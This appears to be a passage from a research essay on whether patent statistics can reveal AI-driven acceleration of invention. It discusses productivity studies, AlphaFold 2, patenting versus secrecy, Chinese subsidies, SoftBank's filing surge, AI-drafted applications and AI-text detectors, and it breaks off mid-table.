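In *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand*, Alderucci, Baviskar and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-labeled patents and found 52,896 AI patents granted in the United States between 1990 and 2018. They linked these to confidential census records. Among manufacturers from 1997 to 2018, having an AI patent was associated with about 27% more revenue per worker and 8% higher total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital a firm uses.

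The result depends on which patents count as AI. When the researchers used the USPTO's AI Patent Dataset instead, the productivity difference fell to about 3%. It was close to zero for firms with AI patents that only the USPTO's classifier found. This could mean that the narrower classifier is better at finding real AI inventions, as the researchers believe, or that it tends to select the kinds of invention that successful firms make.

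Firms with AI patents are unusually large. In 2018 they had 657 employees on average, compared with 154 for all patenting firms and 17 for all American firms. The researchers therefore matched each one with a firm that had no AI patent but was of similar size and age, in the same industry and, where possible, the same state. They found matches for 87% of the firms. After a firm first applied for an AI patent, its revenue per worker rose by about 16% relative to the matched firms.

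The rise in revenue per worker is hard to credit to the patent, because most of it happened before the firm applied. The AI firms' relative revenue per worker was about 15% below its application-year level two years before the application and 12% below it one year before. In the five years afterward it was never more than about 7% above that level, and only one of those five differences was statistically significant. Employment fits the expected pattern better, since it was level before the application and grew quickly afterward.

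The matching also ignored whether the comparison firm patented anything. A firm that begins to patent AI may be doing more research of every kind, and the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of that extra research. Alderucci and colleagues say it is too early to treat the results as strong evidence of cause and effect.

In a more recent presentation, *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues extend the patent data to 2024, use language models to help classify the patents, and add R&D spending to the matching. They again find that productivity rises after a firm's first AI patent, but they still call their conclusions preliminary.

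Acharya and colleagues also found a productivity gain of about 8.5% one year after a firm adopted AI. Few inventions reach customers within a year of a patent application, so better inventions are unlikely to explain most of that gain. AI may have improved other parts of the business, or the adopters may have been improving for other reasons.

### AI and research spending in Spain

If AI is a method of invention, it should make research more rewarding, and firms that use AI might do more research. Arenas Díaz, Piva and Vivarelli (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a complement to other innovation activities*, tested this with a survey of 1,015 Spanish manufacturers. They compared firms' use of AI in 2018 with their spending on R&D and on new equipment in 2022, but did not count patents.

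In 2022, 46% of the AI users did R&D, compared with 24% of the other firms. After accounting for size, industry, region, graduate staff and ties to universities, the gap shrank to about 10 percentage points. AI users were also about 9 points more likely to buy equipment to improve their products, but they were not significantly more likely to pay outsiders for research. The link between AI use and R&D came mainly from large firms and high-tech industries.

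These differences could easily have existed before the firms had AI. Only 10 firms took up AI between 2018 and 2022, and 7 gave it up, which is too few for a before-and-after comparison. The main analysis also doesn't account for how much R&D each firm was doing in 2018. A firm doing a lot of R&D that year would be more likely both to try AI early and to be doing a lot of R&D in 2022.

The survey also defines AI broadly enough to include driverless vehicles and drones, so a factory with a self-driving forklift counts as an AI user even if its engineers have never trained a model.

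Even if AI caused the extra spending, research effort would have risen, but research productivity might not have. The finding is compatible with Arenas Díaz and colleagues' argument that AI serves as a method of invention, but a forecaster would still need to know what the money produced.

### AlphaFold 2 and later patents

Studying a single research tool with a known release date avoids some of these difficulties. AlphaFold 2 does one well-defined task, and researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predicted protein shapes in July 2021. Because experts had not expected it to work so well, few of them could have changed their plans in advance.

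In *AI in Science*, the Innovation Growth Lab's study of AlphaFold 2, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) tracked whether patents cited research that built on the tool. The chance of a patent citation was 22.6% to 34.2% higher than for ordinary work in structural biology, the study of protein shapes, depending on whether they looked at papers or people. If patents cited 10% of ordinary papers, for example, they would cite about 12% to 13% of papers linked to AlphaFold 2.

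They also compared AlphaFold 2 with other important advances in the same field, some using AI and some not. Research that built on those advances had a similar advantage in patent citations. So AlphaFold 2 seems to have had the effect on patents that a good new method usually has, with no visible extra effect from being AI. Google DeepMind (2025) accurately reports that work linked to its tool is significantly more likely to be cited by a patent than typical structural biology, but the comparison with other new methods is more informative about whether AI has a special effect.

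A patent that cites a paper is not necessarily an additional patent. A drug company may cite newer and better research in an application it would have filed anyway.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) study AlphaFold 2 with a design that does not depend on who chose to use it. Of about 570,000 well-documented proteins, scientists had already worked out the shapes of only 8% by experiment. AlphaFold 2 added little for those, but it supplied the missing shapes for the remaining 92%. Hill and Stein could therefore compare research on the two groups before and after 2021.

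Basic research on the newly predicted proteins grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins. This is good evidence that the tool changed what scientists studied, but weaker evidence that they produced more in total, because a biologist who switches from a familiar protein to a neglected one adds to this relative growth without publishing more.

Hill and Stein next looked at early drug research, in which chemists test whether a small molecule binds to a protein. They found no increase in such tests on proteins with newly predicted shapes in the three years after the release. These tests usually come shortly before a drug patent, so the result gives no sign that a large increase in patents was coming. But the estimates are imprecise, and companies often don't publish their tests. Hill and Stein think more basic research may have to come first, in which case not knowing the proteins'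 shapes was only one of several obstacles.

The two studies also show why it matters who uses the tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimentally determined protein structures than the baseline group. Hill and Stein found that the total number of such structures hardly changed. These findings can both be true if the users were a small part of the field, or if other researchers submitted less. The most productive laboratories may also have been the first to use the tool, although Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match researchers by their earlier careers. Patents could show a similar gap between the users' output and the field's total.

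### From individual firms to the whole patent record

Of the usable studies here, only the one by Acharya and colleagues measures how many patents firms file after they start using AI. Judging by its averages, adopters filed nearly three-quarters of the patents in the sample. If AI caused the whole 19% increase in adopters' filings without reducing other firms' filings, it would have raised the sample's total by about 14% over three years, or between 4% and 5% a year. Worldwide applications grew by 6% in 2025, so an effect of that size would be hard to detect in the totals without knowing which firms used AI.

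The estimate also describes an earlier technology. The last patents in the sample date from the year before ChatGPT's release, and the products behind them were mostly tools that a firm's own specialists could use to build prediction models. The Spanish firms reported their AI use in 2018, and the census study of AI patents ends that year. Hill and Stein have data from about three years after AlphaFold 2, but that system can't read a paper, write code or propose an experiment. None of these studies measures how working with a general language model changes inventors' output, so the results can't be extrapolated to the systems now in use.

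## Why firms patent inventions or keep them secret

A firm that starts to file more patents may be inventing more, or it may be patenting inventions it would once have kept secret. Firms choose between patenting and secrecy based on what they expect to gain from a patent, and changes in that expectation have caused some of the largest swings in patent counts.

### What firms want patents for

The textbook reason to patent an invention is to exclude rivals. A company with a patent on a drug molecule can stop anyone else from selling it, and a rival can't easily make a different molecule that does exactly the same thing.

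A patent on one part of a phone does much less, because a phone contains thousands of patented inventions owned by many companies. Each company infringes the others' patents and needs their permission. They often settle this with a cross-licence, in which each lets the other use its patents and the company with the weaker collection pays the difference. A large collection also discourages lawsuits, since anyone who sues can expect to be sued in return. A company may therefore want many patents without caring much about any one of them.

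In a 1994 survey, reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), the economists Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked American manufacturers why they patented inventions. Among those that had patented products, 96% did so to prevent copying and 82% to block rivals from patenting related inventions. Fewer wanted to avoid being sued (59%), improve their reputation (48%), strengthen their position in negotiations (47%) or earn licensing income (28%).

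Attracting investors is another reason for young companies to patent. Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist tested whether patents help start-ups in *What Is a Patent Worth?* (2020). Some American examiners grant patents much more readily than others, and a start-up has little control over which one it gets. Start-ups that won a patent because their first application went to a lenient examiner had 55% higher employment growth over the next five years and found it easier to raise money. Founders therefore have good reason to file early, even if the patent would never stop a competitor.

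Higher fees also discourage patenting, but only modestly. In *On the Price Elasticity of Demand for Patents* (2012), de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie estimated an elasticity of about −0.3 for the American, European and Japanese patent offices, which means a 10% rise in fees would reduce applications by about 3%.

### Why secrecy often works better

Competitors can learn how an invention works from its published patent application. The survey by Cohen and colleagues suggests that many firms prefer secrecy. It asked 1,478 research laboratories what share of their innovations each form of protection had effectively protected.

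| Form of protection | Product innovations | Process innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Being first to market | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Complementary manufacturing | 46% | 43% |
| Complementary sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |
| Other legal protection | 21% | 15% |

("Complementary" means that the firm profits from an invention because it also has the right factories or sales staff.)

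Patents worked especially poorly for processes, meaning new ways of making things. Anyone can buy a rival's product and take it apart, but a process is used inside the rival's factory, where outsiders can't see it. If the rival copies a patented process, the patent owner may never find out.

But publication also has some advantages for the applicant. *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* (Kadowaki and Nagaoka, 2024) points out that it establishes early on that the applicant was first, which can strengthen its claim to the invention. Firms can also combine methods. They can keep a product secret during development, patent it before launch and still rely on being first to market.

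The survey is more than thirty years old and left out software companies, so its percentages shouldn't be applied directly to AI developers. But the difference between products and processes probably matters for AI developers too, because a method of training a model is a process.

### The chip makers' patent race

Firms may file many patents even when they don't think much of them. Semiconductor companies ranked patents in surveys among the least effective ways to profit from an invention, yet their patenting rose sharply in the 1980s.

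In *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001), Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis studied patenting in the American semiconductor industry, using data on about 95 firms from 1979 to 1995 and interviews with people in the industry. The firms' patents per million inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D roughly doubled between 1982 and 1992, from 0.3 to 0.6, while the ratio for American manufacturing as a whole was fairly stable.

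In 1982 Congress created a specialized appeals court for patents, which proved friendlier to patent owners than earlier courts. In the mid-1980s Texas Instruments sued several Asian chip makers and won large royalties, and Polaroid forced Kodak to stop selling instant cameras. A chip maker could not risk a court order shutting down its billion-dollar factory, so it needed patents of its own to trade for the right to use other firms' patents.

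Hall and Ziedonis found that the firms that had invested most in factories and equipment responded most strongly. Managers described going back through their engineers' work for anything they could patent. The new firms that only designed chips had no factories to protect and instead used patents to attract venture capital and keep rivals out of niche markets.

Chip firms produced twice as many patents for the same amount of research in 1992 as they had ten years earlier. Much of the rise probably came from firms becoming more likely to patent their inventions, so patent counts would have overstated the growth in research productivity. The same could happen in AI, where developers also depend on very expensive facilities. If one AI developer won a large patent case against another, the others might quickly build up their own patent collections, and AI patents would surge whether or not research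 had sped up.

### When courts change what firms can patent

Some swings in patenting come from the rules on what a patent can cover. For American software, the most important recent ruling is *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice owned patents on a computerized way to reduce the risk that one side of a financial trade fails to pay. The Supreme Court held that this was an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable.

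*Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020), a study by the US patent office's economists, found that applications in the affected fields became 31% more likely to receive an initial rejection for ineligible subject matter in the 18 months after the Alice ruling. In January 2019 the office told examiners to accept an abstract idea if the claim put it to a practical use. A year later such rejections were 25% less likely. Grants in these fields could therefore fall and recover even if software engineers kept inventing at the same rate.

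The rules on which AI inventions can be patented are still changing. In April 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data, in this case television schedules, is not patentable by itself. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way to train a neural network on a new task without making it forget older ones, and the patent office had found the claims ineligible. Five months after the *Recentive* ruling, a patent office panel reversed that finding because the method improved how the model itself worked. The office then made the panel's decision a precedent for other cases.

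Companies now have a better chance of getting US patents on training methods. If the number of these patents granted rises in the next few years, analysts will have to account for this decision before attributing the increase to faster research.

### How China paid for patents

China accounts for most of the growth in patent applications over the past two decades. According to 观察者网's *中国第一，日本越来越没存在感* (2026), a Chinese news report on Japan Patent Office figures, the world total rose from 1.70 million in 2005 to 3.72 million in 2024. China's applications rose more than tenfold, and by 2024 they were 1.3 times the combined total of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe.

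Part of this growth came from government money. Shanghai began to subsidize patent fees in 1999, and within about a decade almost every province had a similar program. Some local governments paid for the application, some paid a bonus when the patent was granted, and many did both. Where the payments were larger than the fees, an applicant could profit from patenting an invention with no commercial value. Companies also used patents to qualify as "high-tech enterprises", which pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%.

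Officials had targets to meet as well. A national strategy from 2010 called for two million patent applications a year by 2015, counting all types. The five-year plan that began in 2011 set a goal of 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people. (An invention patent is the Chinese equivalent of an ordinary patent elsewhere. China also grants utility models, which are cheaper and go through much lighter examination.)

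Several studies have tried to measure what the subsidies did:

- Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi (2015), in *Patent Statistics: A Good Indicator for Innovation in China?*, linked patents to data on large and medium-sized Chinese companies. They estimated that subsidies raised patent counts by more than 30%. At 30%, about 23 of every 100 patents in the data would not have existed without them. Some subsidies also led companies to write narrower claims, which are easier to get through examination.
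- Zhen Lei, Zhen Sun and Brian Wright studied Zhangjiagang, a city near Shanghai that raised its subsidies in 2006 while its neighbors did not. Applications went up, but they contained fewer claims, which suggests that applicants were splitting inventions to collect more payments.
- Albert Hu, Peng Zhang and Lijing Zhao (2017), in *China as Number One?*, found that the link between companies' patents and their R&D spending weakened between 2007 and 2011, as did the link with labor productivity.

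Dang and Motohashi also found that patents were still correlated with R&D and companies' financial results. So Chinese patent counts still had some value as a measure of invention, although the subsidies made them a worse one.

### The campaign against "abnormal" applications

The central government eventually decided that subsidies were producing too many low-value patents. In January 2021 the Chinese patent office ordered local governments to end all subsidies for patent applications by June of that year. It capped the remaining support for granted patents at half the official fees and told local governments to phase that out by 2025.

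The office also targeted what it calls "abnormal" applications, which include repeated filings of the same invention, filings with made-up data, and filings far beyond what the applicant's research could have produced. In 2021 it flagged about 815,000, and applicants withdrew more than 90% of those in the first three batches. China's Patent Law has required applicants to file in good faith since June 2021, and examiners have been able to reject applications that breach this duty since January 2024.

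Ordinary invention applications in China hardly fell. The largest drop came before the 2021 order, from 1.54 million in 2018 to 1.40 million in 2019. It was the first decline in more than two decades, and WIPO linked it to the government's shift from quantity to quality. By 2021 applications had passed their 2018 peak, and by 2024 they had reached about 1.8 million.

The number of utility models the office granted fell much more, from 3.12 million in 2021 to 2.09 million in 2023. Invention patent grants kept rising for longer, to about 1.05 million in 2024, then fell to 972,000 in 2025, a figure reported in Kangxin's *中国の昨年の特許登録が97.2万件 AI関連の有効件数が世界上位水準* (2026).

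If subsidies had been the main reason for filing, removing them should have caused a lasting drop in invention applications. One possible explanation for why it didn't is that Chinese research has grown enough to replace the lost filings, since the country's R&D spending rose every year. Another is that other incentives have replaced the subsidies. The tax break for high-tech enterprises remained, as did the patent targets. The latest five-year plan aimed for 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people by 2025, and Kangxin puts the actual figure at 16.

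A patent can qualify as high-value if its owner has paid to maintain it for more than ten years or has patented the same invention abroad. It can also qualify simply by belonging to a "strategic emerging industry", such as AI. An AI patent can therefore help a city meet its target even if nobody uses the invention.

This matters for worldwide AI patent counts because China accounts for a large share of them. The Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026) counts patent applications for AI techniques themselves, using the classification code G06N but excluding quantum computing. These applications rose from 1,226 in 2014 to 101,459 in 2023 in China, and from 2,733 to 19,336 in the United States. Over the whole period, Chinese applicants filed 91.3% of the applications in China.

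A 30% subsidy effect could explain only a small part of an 83-fold increase, much of which came after the campaign had begun. Chinese AI research also grew enormously in those years. But estimates of the subsidy effect come from companies of every kind in an earlier period, so they can't show how much of the growth in AI patents came from research and how much from targets.

Japan's share of the world's patent applications, by contrast, fell from 25% to 8% between 2005 and 2024, and its own total fell by almost 30%. Koichi Sumikura, a professor at Japan's National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, says in the same Chinese news report that the decline isn't entirely bad, because Japanese companies have begun to concentrate on better applications. But he worries that inventors worldwide rely less on Japanese science than they used to.

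### SoftBank's sudden lead

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, has not become more selective about what it patents. Few people would have listed it among the leading AI developers in 2023, but by 2025 it was the world's largest owner of generative AI patent families, with 2,985. WIPO reports that SoftBank filed virtually all of them in 2023 and that they were published in 2025.

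Those are only part of SoftBank's filings. Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026), from a Japanese law firm, counts 252 published SoftBank applications in 2023 and 10,600 in 2025. The 2025 total was nearly twice as many as Toyota, the largest applicant in Japan, had published in 2024. Another 18,315 SoftBank applications had appeared by August 2026.

SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, is part of the background to its many patent applications. In June 2023 he told shareholders that he had made 630 inventions in eight months, after a crisis in which he wept for days over how little he had achieved. According to the transcript, SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023), he would wake at night, write an idea in a notebook and send a photograph of the page to his staff, who worked in three shifts and replied within five minutes. One patent firm could not keep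 up, so five were preparing his applications in parallel. He also tested ideas on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time. He said he argued with it for more than ten rounds until it responded that one of them was feasible.

Son repeated in a letter to investors that he expected most of his inventions to be duds (Son (2023), in *CEO Message*). He told shareholders that one or two big successes in a hundred would pay for everything, according to TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises*. With that strategy, it makes sense to file for patents first and find out later which ideas are good.

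In May and June 2023, SoftBank also held a contest for employees' ideas on using generative AI, with a first prize of 10 million yen and smaller prizes for roughly the top 3,000 entries. Employees submitted about 52,000 ideas in ten days and scored one another's entries. The best 11 were presented to Son, who said all of them were ready to become businesses.

The timing fits the patent surge well, given the 18-month wait for publication, but this evidence is only circumstantial. WIPO connects the filings with SoftBank's "broad strategic pivot toward AI", including its investments in data centers, and doesn't mention the contest. Sonoda & Kobayashi say only that the surge may be linked to the company's AI investments. The inventors' names on the applications could help settle the question by showing how many filings came from Son and how many from his staff.

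In 2025 SoftBank held another contest, this time for students in Japan, who could submit any number of ideas for using generative AI. Under the rules (SoftBank, 2025), entrants transferred the right to seek a patent to the company, whose patent department could then file an application. The company could add examples to strengthen the application, and the student would not review the draft. If SoftBank later sold or licensed the patent, the student would get a third of the profit. Entrants could consult AI but could not simply submit its output. These rules don't show how SoftBank treated the staff ideas from 2023, but they do show that the company now sees an idea contest as a possible source of patents.

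Most of the published applications cover business systems rather than how to build AI. Sonoda & Kobayashi find that about 88% of those from 2025 and 2026 have the code G06Q, for computer systems used in business and administration, while only 15% have G06F, for general data processing. A company can file a G06Q application without training a model. Hiroki Kashima, a Japanese patent attorney, writes that earlier AI patents mostly covered how to train a model or use it on new data (加島 (2026), in *生成AIビジネスを保護するための特許明細書の作成および中間処理対応に関する考察*). Businesses that rely on someone else's language model can't see inside it, so he suggests that they patent how their system writes prompts or processes the answers.

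The national figures show the same pattern. AI-related applications in Japan reached about 11,400 in 2023, but those on core AI techniques stayed at about 2,400. The Japan Patent Office found a marked rise in the business category from 2022 to 2023 and attributed it to the rapid development of generative AI. It didn't name SoftBank, but if its definition covers all 2,985 of the SoftBank families that WIPO counted, the company filed about a quarter of the country's AI-related applications that year.

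The official fees for filing on this scale are small for a company of SoftBank's size. A Japanese application costs 14,000 yen, so 10,600 cost about 148 million yen, or roughly $1 million. Examining each application costs at least 138,000 yen, about ten times as much. Applicants have three years to request examination, so the deadlines for applications filed in the second half of 2023 fall between July and December 2026. The patent register should soon show how many of them SoftBank considered worth the larger fee.

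### Fifty thousand extra applications in one month

An even larger surge has since appeared in Japan. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) shows 30,507 patent applications in November 2025 and 82,188 in December. The December figure is about 51,000 higher than in a normal December, which accounts for roughly all of the growth in Japanese applications in 2025.

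Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) calls the surge unusual but gives no cause and names no applicant. SoftBank is an obvious candidate because of its recent filings, but that is a guess. The applications should start to settle the question around June 2027, when those first filed in December 2025 are due to be published after 18 months.

Whoever was responsible, the surge was big enough to affect the world total. Worldwide applications grew by about 220,000 in 2025, and a single month at one patent office would account for more than a fifth of that growth. The 6% increase was the fastest in nearly a decade, but a forecaster who took it as a sign that AI was accelerating invention would have been relying partly on applications that nobody outside the patent office could yet read.

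### How little the leading AI developers patent

WIPO counted just 35 OpenAI patent filings worldwide as of late 2025, which makes SoftBank's numbers look even stranger. OpenAI's filings cover product features, such as image generation, text editing and coding tools, not the underlying models. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed.

| Owner | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2025 |
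|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 |
| Microsoft | 865 |
| IBM | 821 |
| China Southern Power Grid | 622 |
| Adobe | 546 |
| Nvidia | 497 |
| Bosch | 368 |
| OpenAI | 35 filings of all kinds |

By this measure, a regional electricity company in China has done far more generative AI research than the developer of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's figure is low partly because the company had fewer than 1,000 employees until late 2023, and because a count from late 2025 misses most applications filed after the middle of 2024. But there is other evidence of secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, partly because of competition. OpenAI has also promised to use its patents only defensively, which gives up one of the main benefits of owning them.

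Google, by contrast, applied for its patent on the transformer in May 2017, a few weeks before its researchers published the design. Filing first let it publish without losing its rights. DeepMind did much the same with its method for preventing a network from forgetting, also described in a well-known paper. WIPO counts 1,083 generative AI patent families for Alphabet but doesn't give DeepMind's share. Of these, 640 are from 2024 or 2025, so Alphabet's patenting of generative AI has sped up.

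DeepMind's publishing seems to have slowed. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the lab had begun to hold back some research papers, including by delaying "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. If that policy also makes Google less willing to disclose inventions in patents, its filings could become a worse guide to its research just as the research becomes more important.

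Neither Anthropic, the developer of Claude, nor DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, appears in WIPO's account of the largest patent owners. But a lack of patents doesn't always mean secrecy. DeepSeek has described many of its training methods in detailed papers and released its models for anyone to download. Publishing an idea usually prevents others from patenting it later, so a laboratory that only wants to stay free to use its own methods may not need a patent.

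China's large technology companies patent much more. In WIPO's 2024 report on generative AI, which covered 2014 to 2023, Tencent had 2,074 patent families, Baidu 1,234, Alibaba 571 and ByteDance 418. All four develop their own language models. The number of patents is therefore a better indicator of the type of company than of the quality of its models. Large, diversified companies with established patent departments file far more patents than younger laboratories.

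### Why the gap matters for forecasting a takeoff

Much of the research that could lead to a takeoff concerns better ways to train models, choose data and use computing power, and firms have several reasons to keep such discoveries secret.

Copying a patented training method is hard to detect because the method leaves few visible traces in the finished model, and the evidence of copying is on the competitor's computers. A company that patents a hinge, by contrast, can buy a competitor's laptop and look for the hinge. The difficulty of detecting copying also made patents so ineffective for manufacturing processes in the survey by Cohen and colleagues.

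The technology also moves faster than the patent system. An examiner may take years to decide on an application, and by then the laboratory may have replaced the method several times. But the application is published early enough to help rivals. A technique that cuts training costs by 10% could be very valuable for a year, but only while others don't know it. Firms also can't be sure American law would allow the patent, which makes secrecy more attractive.

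Secrecy has risks too. Researchers often change employers, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce agreements that keep people from joining a competitor. A rival may also discover the same method independently and publish or patent it. These risks give laboratories some reason to file patents, which may be why even OpenAI has filed a small number. Research on AI hardware is easier to see in patent records because competitors can inspect chips, so secrecy protects them less. Nvidia's 497 patent families may still understate its research, but they are a better starting point for measuring it than OpenAI's 35 filings are for measuring OpenAI's.

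Even a large acceleration in training methods, though, could be invisible in patent records. Suppose a laboratory makes 200 useful improvements to its training process in a year and files patent applications on 2% of them, or four. If AI then doubles the number of improvements, the laboratory files eight. The four extra applications would make up about one in 9,500 of the generative AI families published in 2025, while SoftBank alone added nearly 3,000.

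The patent count could even fall as AI automates more invention. A laboratory whose AI systems had begun to speed up its research would have more to lose by disclosing how, so it might stop patenting its training methods. Son reasoned the same way in 2023, when he told his shareholders that publication would reveal ideas to competitors and that he would turn some of his inventions into products without patenting them.

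## Patent applications written with AI

Lawsuits, court rulings and government targets change what a firm expects to gain from a patent. But the decision to file also depends on cost, and AI is making applications cheaper to write. Filings can therefore rise even if researchers don't invent more and patents don't become more valuable.

### The effect of a lower price

Drafting an application could take patent attorneys and technical experts 30 to 40 hours and cost $5,000 to $15,000, according to WIPO figures cited in *PatentScore* (Yoo, Xu and Cao, 2025). A language model can write a first draft from an engineer's notes in minutes, though an attorney still has to check it.

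A firm that weighs costs against benefits files an application if the patent's expected value exceeds the full cost of getting it. In a made-up example, a firm makes 100 inventions a year and pays $15,000 per application, with $10,000 for drafting and $5,000 for official fees and its engineers' time. AI then cuts the drafting cost to $2,000, which lowers the full cost to $7,000.

| Expected value of a patent | Average in this group | Inventions | Filed at a cost of $15,000 | Filed at a cost of $7,000 |
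|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | $150,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $15,000 to $50,000 | $25,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $7,000 to $15,000 | $10,000 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Below $7,000 | $2,000 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 30 | 55 |

The company's research hasn't changed, but its applications rise by 83% because its propensity to patent has gone from 30% to 55%. The extra applications are all for weaker inventions, so the total value of everything it files rises by only 12.5%, from $2 million to $2.25 million.

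It is uncertain how strongly real firms would respond. De Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie estimate that a 10% rise in fees reduces applications by about 3%, but fees are only part of the cost of applying. If they make up a fifth of it, a 10% rise in fees raises the full cost by just 2%, so applications fall by 1.5% for every 1% of extra cost. At that rate, halving the full cost would multiply applications by about 2.8. This stretches an estimate based on fees much too far to serve as a forecast, but it suggests that cheaper drafting could matter more than the fee studies seem to imply.

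AI drafting doesn't lower the official fees, which limit how far the cost of an application can fall. US fees have been rising, and Dickinson Wright's *2025 Patent Filing Costs Rise* (2025) puts the January 2025 increase for ordinary patent filings at about 10%.

Cheap drafting could also lead firms to file more applications per invention. A company that used to write one application for a new valve could use a model to draft six more for variations of the valve, and each could form its own patent family.

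### How good the drafts are

In *Can Large Language Models Generate High-quality Patent Claims?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), patent experts compared claims written by several early language models and rated GPT-4's the best. The models wrote good opening claims but did much worse on dependent claims, which add details to an earlier claim. Even GPT-4's claims needed comprehensive revision.

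*Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compared 80 patents written by people with 80 that two commercial tools drafted from the same claims, descriptions and figures. The errors in the human-written patents were mostly superficial, such as typos. The AI drafts had more structural defects, including text that did not match the drawings and faulty cross-references. All three researchers work for Patsnap, which sells AI drafting software, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

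By October 2026 the tools had improved considerably. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI drafts in blind tests. This evidence comes from a few large companies, and a draft that impresses an attorney might still fail in court years later. But a firm deciding whether to file mainly needs a draft that its own attorneys will accept.

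AI can also write a convincing application for something that doesn't work. Stanford University reports that Victoria Fang, Lisa Larrimore Ouellette and Nicholas Ouellette tested two specialized patent tools and ChatGPT-4o on four fluid dynamics technologies, two that existed and two that were hypothetical. The descriptions of the existing technologies generally had enough detail for a skilled researcher to reproduce them, though they also contained mistakes. None of the tools produced a workable solution for the hypothetical technologies, but they still wrote descriptions that looked credible.

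Fang, a former US patent examiner, said the descriptions of both kinds were often good enough to pass the scrutiny examiners currently give them. Examiners have little time and tend to focus on whether an invention is new and non-obvious, not on whether the description would work. The checks for novelty and non-obviousness would still stop some applications, and newer models might solve problems that ChatGPT-4o could not. But the finding weakens the usual advice to count grants instead of applications when quality is in doubt, because an examiner could grant a patent on something nobody has managed to make.

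The three researchers propose requiring inventors to build some version of an invention before they file, or else meet stricter disclosure rules. This requirement would also help people who use patents as data, because each application would again involve work that a language model can't do by generating text.

### Three times as many amateurs in Australia

The clearest sign of AI in filing data comes from Australians who apply without an attorney. Many of them file provisional applications, which cost A$100 and hold a priority date for a year while the applicant decides whether to file a full application. Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) compares the first ten months of each year:

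| Provisional applications, January to October | Average, 2020–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-filed | 934 | 2,563 |
| Filed through an attorney | 2,496 | 2,416 |

Self-filed applications outnumbered those filed by attorneys for the first time in at least three decades. Most came from people and companies that had not appeared on an application since at least 2010. One person filed 48. Mark Summerfield, who writes the blog, can think of no plausible cause except cheap generative AI. Attorneys' filings stayed flat, which supports his explanation, because a general rise in Australian invention should have increased both kinds of filing.

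Patent records don't show what the amateurs used AI for. Some may have asked a chatbot to write up an idea they already had, while others may have asked it for the idea too. Patentology doesn't settle this, but it notes that the most active individuals filed on a wide mix of subjects, with AI, quantum technology and energy among the favorites. That looks more like people trying out a chatbot than doing research.

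Hardly any of this surge is likely to appear in the usual patent statistics. When Summerfield studied self-filed provisional applications in 2017, more than 90% had led to nothing further, and Australia does not publish the ones that applicants abandon. Full applications in Australia fell by about 10% in the first ten months of 2025. Self-filed ones rose from 373 to 559, but still made up only about one in forty full applications.

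Professional applicants could have a much larger effect. Patentology suspects that AI contributed to SoftBank's enormous increase in filings. Son did use GPT-4 to test his ideas, but this doesn't show whether AI wrote the applications. If AI did help write them, it could distort the data without being widely used for drafting. WIPO's *Key takeaways and what comes next* uses Japan as an example of how one large company's change of strategy can reshape a country's innovation statistics.

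Trademarks are a useful comparison because registering a brand name requires no research. In the United States, the share of trademark applications for names the applicant is not yet using has risen over the past two years. Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* link this to AI tools and to lawyers who file many applications at once to see which succeed.

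### Why detectors mistake patents for AI writing

If analysts could tell which applications AI had written, they could at least see how common AI drafting had become. Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ words, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to choose probable words, so AI writing usually has low perplexity. It also tends to have low "burstiness", which means that its predictability varies little from sentence to sentence.

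*The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) tested three free detectors of AI-written text on 500 telecommunications patents granted by the European Patent Office and 500 AI-generated counterparts. Banerjee used five styles of prompt to generate the counterparts. The detectors need no training on labeled examples, and Banerjee ran them on the kind of graphics card found in an ordinary computer because many patent professionals have nothing better.

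| Detector | What it checks | Human-written claims it labeled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Whether the text is less surprising than a baseline calculated from two language models | 78.3% |
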